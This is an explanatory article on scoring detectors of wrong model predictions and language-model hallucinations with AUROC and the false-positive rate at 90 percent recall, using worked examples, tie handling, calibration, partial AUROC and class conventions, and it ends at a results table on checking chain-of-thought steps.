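# Scoring detectors of bad predictions with AUROC and the false-positive rate at 90 percent recall

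## What a detector of bad predictions does

A detector of bad predictions runs alongside a predictive model and gives each prediction a suspicion score, a number used to rank the predictions by how likely they are to be wrong. The model might be an image classifier, a program that reads mammograms or a language model that answers questions. Whoever runs the system uses the scores to decide which predictions to accept and which to hold back. Researchers call this task misclassification detection, error detection, failure prediction or, for language models, hallucination detection.

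Researchers usually sum up a detector's performance in one or two numbers. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. FPR90 is the share of good predictions that the detector flags when its threshold is just low enough to catch 90 percent of the bad ones. Papers differ in how they use the few terms that define these metrics, and sometimes give the same term opposite meanings.

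### From a score to a flag

A model makes a prediction from an input, and the detector gives that prediction a score, with higher scores meaning more suspicion. The detector flags the prediction if its score reaches a threshold that the operator fixed in advance, and otherwise lets it through. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) describes this system as a pair of functions (m, g), where m is the classifier and g is a confidence score. The system outputs m's prediction for an input x if g(x) ≥ τ, and filters it otherwise. Negating the confidence score gives a suspicion score, s = −g.

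What happens to a flagged prediction depends on the application. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline in which the system outputs "I do not know" instead of the language model's answer. In *Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model* (Qiu and Miikkulainen, 2022), the detector flags the prediction for a human observer to evaluate.

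Sarah Verboom of Radboud University Medical Center and her colleagues tested an arrangement of this second kind on screening mammograms. Their AI system gave each examination a probability of malignancy and a separate estimate of how uncertain that probability was. According to the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Improves Mammogram Interpretation*, the AI reading was accepted only when the system was confident, and radiologists double-read the rest. The ASCO Post's *Hybrid AI Approach With Uncertainty Quantification for Mammography Reading* reports that radiologists' workload fell by 38 percent while cancer detection and call-back rates matched those of ordinary double reading. The suspicion score here is the uncertainty estimate, not the probability of cancer, so a confident finding of cancer gets a low suspicion score.

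### Where suspicion scores come from

The score that takes the least computation comes from the model's own output. A neural classifier typically ends in a softmax, a function that turns the network's raw outputs into one positive number per class, with all the numbers summing to 1. The class with the largest number becomes the prediction. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed using that largest number, the maximum softmax probability, as a baseline score, with lower values marking more suspicious predictions.

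Another family of scores measures disagreement among repeated samples. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, ask a language model the same question several times, group the answers by meaning and compute the entropy over the groups. Answers scattered over many meanings give a high score. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib may name one variant of the KRAS protein on one try and a different variant on the next, and only one of them is correct. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the method misses errors the model repeats on every try, because these produce no disagreement.

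A developer can also train a separate classifier, often called a probe, on the model's internal activations, the numbers a network computes between input and output. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) fits a plain logistic regression probe at every layer and keeps the one that best separates errors from the rest. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) points out that a probe that compares answers across many questions may succeed merely by recognizing hard questions, and that comparing a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question avoids this problem.

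It isn't settled which family works best. Averaged over 30 combinations of task and model, Farquhar and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.687 for a logistic regression on the final hidden state. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports nearly the reverse, with probes reaching at least 80 percent accuracy on every natural-language benchmark and sampling-based methods mostly near chance. The two studies used different models, benchmarks and layers (the final layer in the first, the best one in the second), which may explain part of the gap. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets under one protocol and concluded that effectiveness depends on the task and the underlying model. They also found that access to a model's internals raises the best attainable performance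 but doesn't guarantee a gain. Access often decides the choice anyway, because a probe needs those internals, while some disagreement scores need only the text of the answers.

### The four outcomes and their rates

Suppose a detector has scored 30 predictions, and someone has checked each of them and marked it W for wrong or R for right. From most to least suspicious, the list runs:

5W 1R 2W 2R 1W 4R 1W 5R 1W 8R

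The ranking starts with five wrong predictions, then a right one, then two wrong ones, and has 10 wrong and 20 right predictions in total. If the threshold is just below the eleventh prediction, the detector flags the top eleven, and every prediction falls into one of four cells.

| | Bad predictions (10) | Good predictions (20) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (11) | Caught errors: 8 | False alarms: 3 |
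| Not flagged (19) | Missed errors: 2 | Good predictions left alone: 17 |

The rates differ only in which cells go above and below the line:

- Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of bad predictions that the detector flags: 8/10, or 80 percent.
- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of good predictions that the detector flags: 3/20, or 15 percent.
- Precision is the share of flagged predictions that are bad: 8/11, or 73 percent.
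- The error rate is the share of all predictions that are bad: 10/30, or 33 percent. It describes the model, and no choice of threshold changes it.

The false-positive rate is the share of good predictions that the detector flags, which here is 3 out of 20, or 15 percent. People confuse it with the share of flags that are false alarms, which is 3 out of 11, or 27 percent, and equals 1 minus precision.

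An operating point is a threshold together with the recall and false-positive rate it gives, and one ranked list has many. If the detector flags only the top five, recall drops to 50 percent, but there are no false alarms. If it flags everything, recall and the false-positive rate are both 100 percent. The ROC curve plots the recall and false-positive rate of every operating point.

The meaning of "true positive" and "false positive" depends on which class is called positive. This report counts bad predictions as positives, and Li and colleagues likewise count hallucinated responses as positives. Jaeger and colleagues count correct predictions as positives, so a "false positive" in their formulas is an error that the filter missed. A false-positive rate copied from a paper without checking which class is positive may therefore be the wrong quantity.

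### Why plain accuracy misleads

A detector's accuracy is the share of predictions it handles correctly, either by flagging a bad one or by not flagging a good one. Accuracy can be misleading because bad predictions are usually rare. In a test set of 1,000 predictions, 100 of them wrong, a detector that never flags anything catches no errors but is still 90 percent accurate, because it is right about the 900 good predictions.

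A detector that catches 80 of 100 errors and raises false alarms on 90 of 900 good predictions is right about 890 of the 1,000 predictions, so its accuracy is 89 percent. A detector that flags nothing is 90 percent accurate. Recall and the false-positive rate, here 80 percent and 10 percent, describe the first detector much more fairly. Each is calculated within one class, so the large number of good predictions can't hide how well the detector catches the bad ones.

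Hendrycks and Gimpel gave this as their reason for not comparing detectors by accuracy, and their experiments include error rates below 10 percent. Their classifier for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, erred on 1.69 percent of test images, so a detector that never flags a prediction would be more than 98 percent accurate.

### Wrong predictions and unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection, a neighbouring field, uses the same scores and metrics for a different task. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) defines it as detecting test samples that come from a different distribution than the training data, which in most work means samples from classes absent from training. The detector therefore has to identify unusual inputs, whether or not the model's predictions on them are wrong.

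Jaeger and colleagues describe the difference in terms of labels. A failure label marks the predictions that the classifier got wrong, and an outlier label marks the inputs that came from elsewhere. The formula for AUROC is the same with either label. They illustrate this with a hypothetical classifier that tells apes from bears. If it is shown an ape of a breed that was missing from the training data, it may well answer "ape" correctly. It may also misclassify an ordinary bear. Scoring a detector against the outlier label gives it credit for not flagging that bear. The two labels agree on a photograph of a house number, since every answer the classifier can give is wrong.

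The same score can also perform quite differently on the two tasks. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the maximum softmax probability on the digit classifier and measured an AUROC of 97 percent for telling misclassified digits from correctly classified ones, but 85 percent for telling digits from notMNIST, a set of typeface characters. So a good result on one task doesn't carry over to the other. Jaeger and colleagues argue that anyone whose stated aim is to catch a classifier's failures should test against the failure label. They make an exception where there is no classifier, as in some anomaly detection.

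Papers draw the boundary between the fields differently. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), a survey, limits misclassification detection to errors on inputs from the training distribution, whereas Jaeger and colleagues want detectors tested on failures from every source, including shifted inputs. Papers also differ on which class is positive. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), familiar images are the positives, so the false-positive rate at 95 percent recall is the share of unfamiliar images that the detector labels familiar when it correctly labels 95 percent of the familiar ones.

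### Ranking and calibration

A threshold only requires the suspicion scores to put bad predictions above good ones, an ability called ranking or discrimination. Calibration is a separate property. A score is calibrated if, among all the predictions that receive the value p, a share p are bad, so a calibrated score of 0.3 corresponds to a 30 percent chance of error. Most papers define calibration equivalently in terms of confidence and correctness.

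A score can be perfectly calibrated without separating bad predictions from good ones, or separate them perfectly while being badly calibrated. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give the example of a model that attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is correct 60 percent of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. The equivalent on the 1,000-prediction test set is a detector that gives every prediction a suspicion score of 0.10, so the operator can only flag all of them or none. Suppose instead that a detector gives 0.002 to each of the 100 bad predictions and 0.001 to each of the 900 good ones. A threshold of 0.0015 flags every bad prediction and no good ones. But as a probability of error, 0.002 is far too low, since all 100 predictions with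 that score are wrong.

The operator can set such a threshold without calibrated scores. Jaeger and colleagues describe using a validation set with known outcomes to find the cut-off that filters, say, 20 percent of cases or leaves at most 5 percent errors among the rest, and then keeping that cut-off in use. Calibration matters when somebody has to read the score itself, such as a doctor who is told the risk is 0.8. Some researchers think the detection literature has neglected calibration. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) calls evaluation by ranking alone incomplete and potentially misleading. That criticism is fair if the scores are to serve as probabilities, but irrelevant if they are only compared with a threshold.

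The reverse mistake, taking good calibration as evidence of a good detector, seems to me worse for anyone who wants to filter errors.

As Qiu and Miikkulainen note, recalibration methods generally preserve the order of the scores, so they don't help separate correct from incorrect predictions. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) reports that better calibration can even come with worse separation. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), three confidence signals had nearly the same calibration error, between 0.036 and 0.043, and the difference was indistinguishable from zero. But resolution, which measures how well a score sorts cases by their actual accuracy, was more than twice as high for agreement among answers as for the confidence the model stated in words. The factor of two is rough because the pooled figures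 come from different sets of questions for each signal.

Yona and colleagues used a simulation to measure how many valid answers are lost when a model's confidence doesn't fully separate them from errors. Their simulated model errs on 25 percent of questions, and its confidence is well calibrated, with an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce the error rate among the answers it still gives to 5 percent, the operator has to discard 52 percent of the valid answers (the false-positive rate).

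## AUROC: the chance that a bad prediction is ranked above a good one

AUROC summarizes the whole ROC curve as one number between 0 and 1. Radar engineers developed the curve during the Second World War to detect enemy objects, hence the name "receiver operating characteristic". Drawing the curve requires only a ranked list of predictions, each marked right or wrong.

### Drawing the curve

The curve starts with the threshold above every score in the list of 30 predictions. The detector flags nothing, so recall and the false-positive rate are both zero. The threshold then moves down past one prediction at a time. Each wrong prediction it passes is one more of the 10 errors caught, so the curve goes up by 10 percentage points. Each correct prediction it passes is one more false alarm out of a possible 20, so the curve goes right by 5 points. When the threshold has passed all 30, the detector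 flags everything and the curve has reached the top right corner.

| Next in the list | Curve moves | False-positive rate | Recall | Correctly ordered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 wrong | up 5 | 0% | 50% | 5 × 20 = 100 |
| 1 right | right 1 | 5% | 50% | |
| 2 wrong | up 2 | 5% | 70% | 2 × 19 = 38 |
| 2 right | right 2 | 15% | 70% | |
| 1 wrong | up 1 | 15% | 80% | 1 × 17 = 17 |
| 4 right | right 4 | 35% | 80% | |
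| 1 wrong | up 1 | 35% | 90% | 1 × 13 = 13 |
| 5 right | right 5 | 60% | 90% | |
| 1 wrong | up 1 | 60% | 100% | 1 × 8 = 8 |
| 8 right | right 8 | 100% | 100% | |

Each step to the right adds a column to the area under the curve, 1/20 wide and as tall as the recall at that point. The list gives one column of height 0.5, two of 0.7, four of 0.8, five of 0.9 and eight of 1.0. The heights add up to 17.6, so the area is 17.6/20 = 0.88.

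### Counting pairs

Counting pairs of predictions gives the same number without a drawing. Pairing every wrong prediction with every right one makes 10 × 20 = 200 pairs. A pair is correctly ordered if the wrong prediction has the higher score. The five wrong predictions at the top each outrank all 20 right ones. The next two each outrank 19, because one right prediction is above them. Continuing down the list, as in the last column of the table, gives 176 correctly ordered pairs, and 176/200 = 0.88.

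A grid over the plot, with one row for each wrong prediction and one column for each right one, shows why the two methods must agree. Each of the 200 cells stands for one pair and takes up 1/200 of the area. A cell lies under the curve exactly when its wrong prediction comes before its right one in the list, because the curve then climbs through the cell's row before crossing its column. Sameni (2025), in *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves*, derives the same identity for continuous score distributions, where the area equals the probability that a randomly drawn positive scores above an independently drawn negative.

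An AUROC of 0.88 means that the detector ranks the bad prediction above the good one in 88 percent of pairs, not that it catches 88 percent of errors or that 88 percent of its flags are correct.

A test set of 1,000 predictions with 100 errors already has 90,000 pairs, so it's easier to work from ranks. Give the least suspicious prediction rank 1, the next rank 2, and so on up. Let m be the number of bad predictions, n the number of good ones and R the sum of the ranks of the bad ones. Then

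U = R − m(m + 1)/2 and AUROC = U/(mn).

U is the Mann–Whitney statistic, which statisticians use to test whether one group tends to have higher values than another. It equals the number of correctly ordered pairs. If all m bad predictions were at the bottom of the list, their ranks would add up to 1 + 2 + … + m = m(m + 1)/2, and no pair would be correctly ordered. A bad prediction's rank rises by one for each good prediction below it. In the list of 30, the bad predictions have ranks 30, 29, 28, 27, 26, 24, 23, 20, 15 and 9, which sum to 231. Subtracting 10 × 11/2 = 55 leaves 176 correctly ordered pairs.

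### Ties and coarse scores

Detectors often give the same score to several predictions. No threshold can separate a wrong prediction from a right one with the same score, and the pair counts as half correct. On the plot, the threshold passes the whole tied group at once and the curve moves diagonally, so half of the group's cells lie under the line. *Translational biomarker discovery in clinical metabolomics* gives the trapezoidal rule as an easy way to calculate the area. The rule joins successive points with straight lines, so it automatically gives tied pairs half credit. The rank formula gives each tied prediction the average of the ranks the tied group occupies.

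Ties become common when the score is coarse, as when a language model states its confidence on a five-level scale. Suppose the detector puts the 30 predictions into five levels of six, in the same order as before. From the most suspicious level to the least, the levels contain 5 wrong and 1 right, 3 and 3, 1 and 5, 1 and 5, and 0 and 6. Of the 200 pairs, 160 are correctly ordered, 24 are tied and 16 are in the wrong order. Giving ties half credit makes the AUROC (160 + 12) / 200 = 0.86. Counting ties as correct would give 0.92 for the same scores, and counting them as wrong would give 0.80, so it matters how the evaluation code handles ties.

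The drop from 0.88 to 0.86 is small, but the operator has lost most of the available thresholds. AUROC also reflects little of this loss in an even coarser detector that gives the top five predictions one score and the other 25 a lower one. The top five are all wrong and rank above all 20 right predictions, while the other five wrong predictions tie with the right ones, so AUROC is (100 + 50)/200 = 0.75. The operator can only catch half of the errors or flag everything, even though 0.75 looks respectable.

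Something close to this happens with small language models. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, asked seven of them 524 trivia questions and had them state a confidence from 0 to 100. On average, the models gave 91.7 percent of their answers a confidence of 95 or more. AUROC still ranged from 0.527 to 0.683, which Cacioli attributes to the few answers with lower confidence. The prompt was minimal, and a more elaborate one might have produced more varied confidences.

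Ties can also come from the evaluation code. For *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026), Cacioli collected stated confidence from 33 models on 1,500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The program that read the replies filled in 50 whenever it couldn't find a confidence, which happened for 980 of the 1,500 replies from GPT-oss-120B. The first version of the paper described the resulting AUROC of 0.530 as an odd trait of the model. On the 518 replies with a genuine confidence, AUROC was 0.800. Those 518 may not be typical of all the questions, but the 0.530 was plainly an artefact. Counting how many predictions share each score would quickly expose such a problem.

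### Why the metric caught on

AUROC is appealing mainly because counting pairs requires no threshold, so researchers can compare detectors before deciding how many false alarms are acceptable.

The count also depends only on the order of the scores. Any strictly increasing transformation, such as taking logarithms or multiplying by 100, leaves the order of every pair unchanged. The badly calibrated detector from the earlier example, with scores of 0.002 and 0.001, therefore has an AUROC of 1. Rounding can change the AUROC because it can create ties.

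Because AUROC ignores the scale of the scores, it can compare a probability with an entropy or a distance, but it doesn't show how often predictions with a particular score are wrong. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026), Solar Decide had a slightly higher AUROC than Kev 4B, 0.811 against 0.784. But among answers to which the model gave a probability of at least 0.90, Solar Decide was wrong 10.8 percent of the time and Kev 4B 3.0 percent. Kev 4B gave a probability that high to 199 of its 1,273 answers, and Solar Decide to 1,017.

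The error rate doesn't affect the expected AUROC either, because each pair contains one bad and one good prediction, however common each kind is. If every good prediction in the list of 30 appeared ten times, the error rate would fall from 33 percent to under 5 percent, but 1,760 of the 2,000 pairs would be correctly ordered and AUROC would still be 0.88. Sameni shows the same for the whole ROC curve, whose shape depends on the distribution of scores within each class, not on the proportions of the classes.

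That holds only if the scores within each class stay the same. Replacing the model with a more accurate one changes which predictions are bad, and usually their scores too, so AUROC values for different models aren't automatically comparable. A low error rate also makes the estimate less precise because it leaves few independent pairs. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.876 for GPT-4.1 nano on invented cases of memory loss, but the model got 101 of 108 cases right, so the figure is based on only seven errors. If a model makes no errors, there are no pairs and AUROC is undefined.

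Chance level is always 0.5, because scores unrelated to whether predictions are right will rank a bad prediction above a good one half the time. The expected curve is then the diagonal. Below 0.5, the detector tends to rank good predictions as more suspicious than bad ones. In *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026) scored answers by how much they varied over five paraphrases of the question. For the model Gemma 3 27B, this score had an AUROC of 0.761 on trivia questions from TriviaQA but 0.334 on grade-school maths problems from GSM8K. Reversing the score would raise the maths AUROC to 0.666 but lower the trivia AUROC to 0.239. The maths figure deserves some caution because Taparia and colleagues judged answers by their word overlap with a reference solution, which is a crude test of whether a calculation is right.

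Swapping the positive and negative classes and reversing the score leaves AUROC unchanged, but it can change FPR90. Hendrycks and Gimpel write the AUROC symmetry as P(S > E) = P(−E > −S), where S is the confidence score of a correct prediction and E that of an error. In the list of 30, the same 176 pairs are correctly ordered whether the task is to find errors by suspicion or correct predictions by confidence. Reversing only the labels or only the score gives 1 − AUROC, which is 0.12 here. A result that far below chance is often a sign of this mistake.

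Hendrycks and Gimpel chose AUROC in 2016 for detecting misclassified examples largely because it doesn't require choosing a threshold, which they pointed out depends on the trade-off between missed errors and false alarms. Besides their result on handwritten digits, they reported an AUROC of 93 percent on CIFAR-10 and 87 percent on CIFAR-100, two sets of small colour images with 10 and 100 classes. AUROC fell as the classifier's error rate rose. The error rate was 1.7 percent on the digits, 5.0 percent on CIFAR-10 and 20.7 percent on CIFAR-100. This is consistent with the invariance, because each task had a different classifier, and the scores differed along with the error rates.

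They wrote that AUROC isn't ideal when one class is much more common than the other, and also reported the area under the precision-recall curve. In a footnote, they graded 90 to 100 percent as excellent, 80 to 90 as good, 70 to 80 as fair, 60 to 70 as poor and anything lower as a fail, but called this interpretation debatable and imprecise. *Translational biomarker discovery in clinical metabolomics* gives the same grades as a rough guide. These grades are of little use to an operator, because whether an AUROC of 0.88 is good enough depends on the consequences of a missed error and of a false alarm.

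### Recent results on language models

AUROC has since become a standard metric for finding errors by language models. Xia and colleagues made it one of the two main metrics in the experiments for their 2025 survey, together with the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of answers rejected. Results from 2026 vary a great deal with the model, the task and the score:

| Source | Model and task | Score | AUROC |
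|---|---|---|---|
| *Benchmarking decision models* | GPT-6 Luna Decisions, medical multiple-choice questions | Probability of the chosen option | 0.895 |
| Cacioli's atlas | Claude Opus 4.6, MMLU | Stated confidence | 0.806 |
| Cacioli's atlas | GPT-5.4, MMLU | Stated confidence | 0.649 |

The two MMLU values come from the same questions and the same prompt, which asked for an answer and a confidence without any reasoning first. They show that the confidence GPT-5.4 states under this prompt is a weak signal of its errors, but the model may still have a usable signal that this prompt doesn't elicit. Cacioli found that a model's result with one way of asking for confidence did not predict its result with another way on a different set of questions.

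A score can also have a high AUROC without measuring the model's uncertainty. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, tested 46 uncertainty scores and used answer length as a baseline. On RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked statements that the supplied documents don't support, answer length had the highest AUROC for Llama 2 13B, at 0.75, followed by a score based on the model's attention weights, at 0.69. Longer answers had more room for an unsupported statement. The share of answers with at least one rose from 27 percent in the shortest fifth to 85 percent in the longest.

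### What the average hides

When Agnimo and colleagues compared only answers of similar length, the AUROC of the length baseline fell to between 0.54 and 0.57. Most of its success had come from pairs of one long and one short answer. AUROC averages over all pairs, including pairs of very different predictions, so a detector can do well on the whole test set without being much use within any one kind of case. Similarly, in Cacioli's atlas, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.712 overall, but 0.889 on applied and professional subjects and 0.485, about chance, on natural science.

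AUROC also equals the average recall over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100 percent, weighted equally. In the list of 30, the eight columns beyond a false-positive rate of 60 percent contribute 0.40 of the total 0.88, but an operator would reach them only by flagging more than 12 of the 20 good predictions. In the test set of 1,000, half of the range consists of thresholds at which the detector flags more than 450 of the 900 good predictions, which few people would want.

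*The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* describes the same complaint in medicine, where the average includes operating points of little clinical relevance. Critics also object that doctors don't meet patients in pairs, one sick and one healthy. This objection applies to error detection too, since an operator judges one prediction at a time. Because AUROC averages over operating points, two detectors with the same AUROC can have very different FPR90s.

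### Partial AUROC

The direct remedy is partial AUROC, which measures the area under the curve only from a false-positive rate of zero up to the highest rate the operator will accept. With a limit of 10 percent, the list of 30 contributes two columns, of heights 0.5 and 0.7, and the partial area is (0.5 + 0.7)/20 = 0.06.

On its own, 0.06 is hard to interpret, because even a perfect detector would only get 0.10. *Quantitative maps of genetic interactions in yeast* divides the area by the width of the range, which here gives 0.60, the average recall within it. Chance on that scale is 0.05, not 0.5. *omicsNPC* instead uses a formula by the statistician D. K. McClish that puts the result back on the familiar scale. For a range from 0 to r, the formula is

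½ × (1 + (A − r²/2)/(r − r²/2)),

where A is the partial area and r²/2 is the area that chance would give. The example comes to 0.79. A partial AUROC of 0.06, 0.60 or 0.79 can thus describe the same detector over the same range, so a paper has to state which scale it uses.

The choice of range is also somewhat arbitrary, and it can change which detector scores higher. Suppose a second detector ranks the same 30 predictions, and its list begins 4W 1R 2W 1R 3W 2R. Up to a false-positive rate of 10 percent, its average recall is 0.50, compared with 0.60 for the original detector. Up to 20 percent, the second detector is ahead, with 0.70 compared with 0.675. The data don't determine which limit is right, so the operator should set it before seeing the results, based on how many false alarms the reviewers can handle.

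The other drawback of a partial area is that it uses less of the data. *A novel estimator for the two-way partial AUC* defines the partial area as the probability that a positive outscores a negative and that the negative's score lies in the chosen range. In the list of 30, limiting the false-positive rate to 10 percent leaves only the two most suspicious right predictions, and 20 of the 200 pairs. In the test set of 1,000, it leaves 90 of the 900 good predictions. *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* warns that comparisons of partial areas may lack statistical power, partly for this reason. *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* describes an example from McClish, which compared one person's readings of CT scans with and without the patient's clinical history. The two curves differed significantly at a false-positive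 rate of exactly 10 percent, but not over the range from 0 to 10 percent.

A limit on false alarms is also wrong for an operator who has to catch nearly every error. In the list of 30, recall is only 70 percent when the false-positive rate reaches 10 percent, so the partial area doesn't measure how many false alarms it would take to catch 90 percent of the errors. *A novel estimator for the two-way partial AUC* also defines a version that restricts recall instead, and the operator could set the range to 90 to 100 percent. But the result then depends on the least suspicious tenth of the bad predictions, which is ten errors in the test set of 1,000 and one in the list of 30.

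## The false-positive rate at 90 percent recall

FPR90 is the false-positive rate at the threshold where the detector catches 90 percent of the bad predictions, whereas AUROC averages over all thresholds. Lower is better, and a perfect detector scores 0. A detector that assigns random scores gets about 0.90, because it has to flag about 90 percent of all predictions to catch 90 percent of the bad ones.

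### Finding the threshold

The calculation starts from the same ranked list as the ROC curve:

1. Sort the predictions from most to least suspicious.
2. Lower the threshold one prediction at a time until the detector flags at least 90 percent of the bad predictions.
3. Count the good predictions above the threshold and divide by the total number of good predictions.

The list of 30 predictions runs 5W 1R 2W 2R 1W 4R 1W 5R 1W 8R. Ten of them are wrong, so the detector has to catch nine to reach 90 percent recall. The ninth wrong prediction is sixteenth in the list, with seven right predictions above it, so FPR90 is 7/20 = 0.35. For FPR95 the detector would have to catch 9.5 wrong predictions, which means all ten. Twelve right predictions rank above the tenth wrong one, so FPR95 is 12/20 = 0.60.

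In symbols, let m be the number of bad predictions and n the number of good ones. Let k be 0.9m rounded up to a whole number, and let t be the kth highest suspicion score among the bad predictions. Then

FPR90 = (number of good predictions with a score of at least t) / n.

Like AUROC, FPR90 depends only on the order of the scores and doesn't change if good predictions become more common but keep the same distribution of scores.

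The rounding matters when there are few errors. With fewer than ten, a detector must catch all of them to reach 90 percent recall, so FPR90 equals FPR95. Reaching 95 percent recall requires catching every error when there are fewer than 20. GPT-4.1 nano made only seven errors on the memory-loss cases described earlier, so an FPR90 for that experiment would depend entirely on the error the detector rated least suspicious. The test set of 1,000 has 100 errors, so the detector has to catch exactly 90 for FPR90 and 95 for FPR95, and no rounding is needed.

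### Ties and interpolation

The false-positive rate can depend on how it is read off the curve. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2026) follows the "at least" rule, using the threshold with the lowest recall that is still at least 95 percent. In the list of 30, recall jumps from 90 to 100 percent, so a program that instead used the closest recall below 95 percent would report an FPR95 of 0.35.

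Recall can also stay at the target while the false-positive rate rises. In the list of 30, recall reaches exactly 90 percent at a false-positive rate of 0.35 and doesn't rise again until 0.60. The "at least" rule gives 0.35, but code that looks up "90 percent" in a table of points and returns the last match will give 0.60.

Drawing straight lines between the points of the curve makes no difference to FPR95 here, because the curve goes straight up from 90 to 100 percent. It does make a difference when scores are tied. Suppose the detector puts the same 30 predictions into the five levels of six from the AUROC example:

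| Levels flagged | Errors caught | False alarms | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 5 | 1 | 50% | 0.05 |
| Top 2 | 8 | 4 | 80% | 0.20 |
| Top 3 | 9 | 9 | 90% | 0.45 |
| Top 4 | 10 | 14 | 100% | 0.70 |
| All 5 | 10 | 20 | 100% | 1.00 |

FPR90 rises from 0.35 to 0.45, although AUROC falls only from 0.88 to 0.86. Under the "at least" rule, FPR95 is 0.70. Interpolation gives 0.575, halfway between the third and fourth rows. The system would have to flag a random half of the predictions at the fourth level to achieve that rate, which no threshold on the score can do. The "at least" rule always gives a rate that some threshold achieves, so I think it's the better default.

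A third possibility is to interpolate between the scores, for example by placing the threshold nine tenths of the way from the tenth error's score up to the ninth's. Five right predictions lie between those two errors, and the threshold could fall anywhere among these five, or above or below them all, so FPR90 could be anything from 0.35 to 0.60. Taking the logarithm of the scores might change FPR90.

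With very coarse scores, FPR90 can jump to 1. The two-level detector from the AUROC section reaches 90 percent recall only by flagging everything, despite its AUROC of 0.75. Something similar may have happened when Zhao and colleagues tested several kinds of classifier as detectors. On one task, a random forest had an AUROC of 61.7 percent and an FPR95 of 100 percent. A dummy classifier that ignored its input also had an FPR95 of 100 percent, though random scores without ties would give about 95. Ties would explain both results. A random forest averages the votes of a limited number of decision trees, so many predictions can get a score of exactly zero. If those include more than 5 percent of the errors, reaching 95 percent recall requires a threshold of zero, which flags every prediction.

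### Which class is positive

Unlike AUROC, FPR90 generally changes when the evaluator swaps the classes and reverses the score. With right predictions as the positives, the system accepts predictions from the list of 30 in order, starting with the least suspicious. To accept 18 of the 20 right predictions, it has to accept three of the ten wrong ones, so the false-positive rate is 0.30. The nineteenth right prediction comes immediately after the eighteenth, so the rate at 95 percent recall is also 0.30.

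| Positive class | False-positive rate | At 90% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions | Share of right predictions flagged | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Right predictions | Share of wrong predictions accepted | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The two versions use different points on the same ROC curve. In the first, the evaluator fixes recall at 90 percent and reads off the false-positive rate. In the second, the evaluator fixes the false-positive rate at 10 percent and reads off the share of errors the detector misses, which is 30 percent when recall is 70 percent. One number can't be calculated from the other alone.

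Papers use both versions under the same name. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) reports that some papers treat familiar images as positives, others treat unfamiliar images as positives, and some don't mention which. It cites a benchmark and another paper that report different metrics as FPR95.

In simulations by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, three detectors have the same AUROC, 84.68 percent, but their ranking by FPR95 depends on which class counts as positive. With unfamiliar images as positives, their FPR95 values are 61, 46 and 63 percent, so the second detector is the best. With the classes exchanged, the values are 46, 80 and 54 percent, and the second detector is the worst. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues warn that reporting only one of the two results can be misleading.

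The same split exists in work on wrong predictions. In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) count correct predictions as positives. Their baseline, the maximum softmax probability of a ResNet110 network, has an FPR95 of 45 percent on CIFAR-10 images. This figure is the share of misclassified images that the system accepts when it accepts 95 percent of the correctly classified ones, not the share of correct predictions that it wrongly flags.

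*Utilizing Network Features to Detect Erroneous Inputs* (Gorbett and Blanchard, 2020) uses the opposite convention, with erroneous inputs as the positives. Its positive class is also broader, because it includes corrupted, adversarial and unfamiliar images as well as ordinary misclassifications.

### Checking the steps of a chain of thought

Zhao and colleagues also count errors as positives, as the examples here do. They wanted to detect faulty steps in a chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a language model writes before its answer. They ran Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on true-or-false logic expressions, arithmetic expressions and grade-school maths problems from GSM8K.

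Zhao and colleagues' method, CRV, replaces parts of the model with substitutes whose features are easier to interpret. For each step, it builds a graph of how those features influenced one another and the output. A classifier then gives the step a suspicion score based on statistics of the graph, such as how many features were active and how densely they were connected. They compared CRV with ten other scores, including softmax confidence, entropy and probes on the model's hidden states.

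| Task | Share of steps that are wrong | CRV: AUROC | CRV: FPR95 | Lowest FPR95 among the other scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic expressions | 0.2% | 75.9% | 79.2% | 88.4% |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 92.5% | 37.1% | 63.3% |
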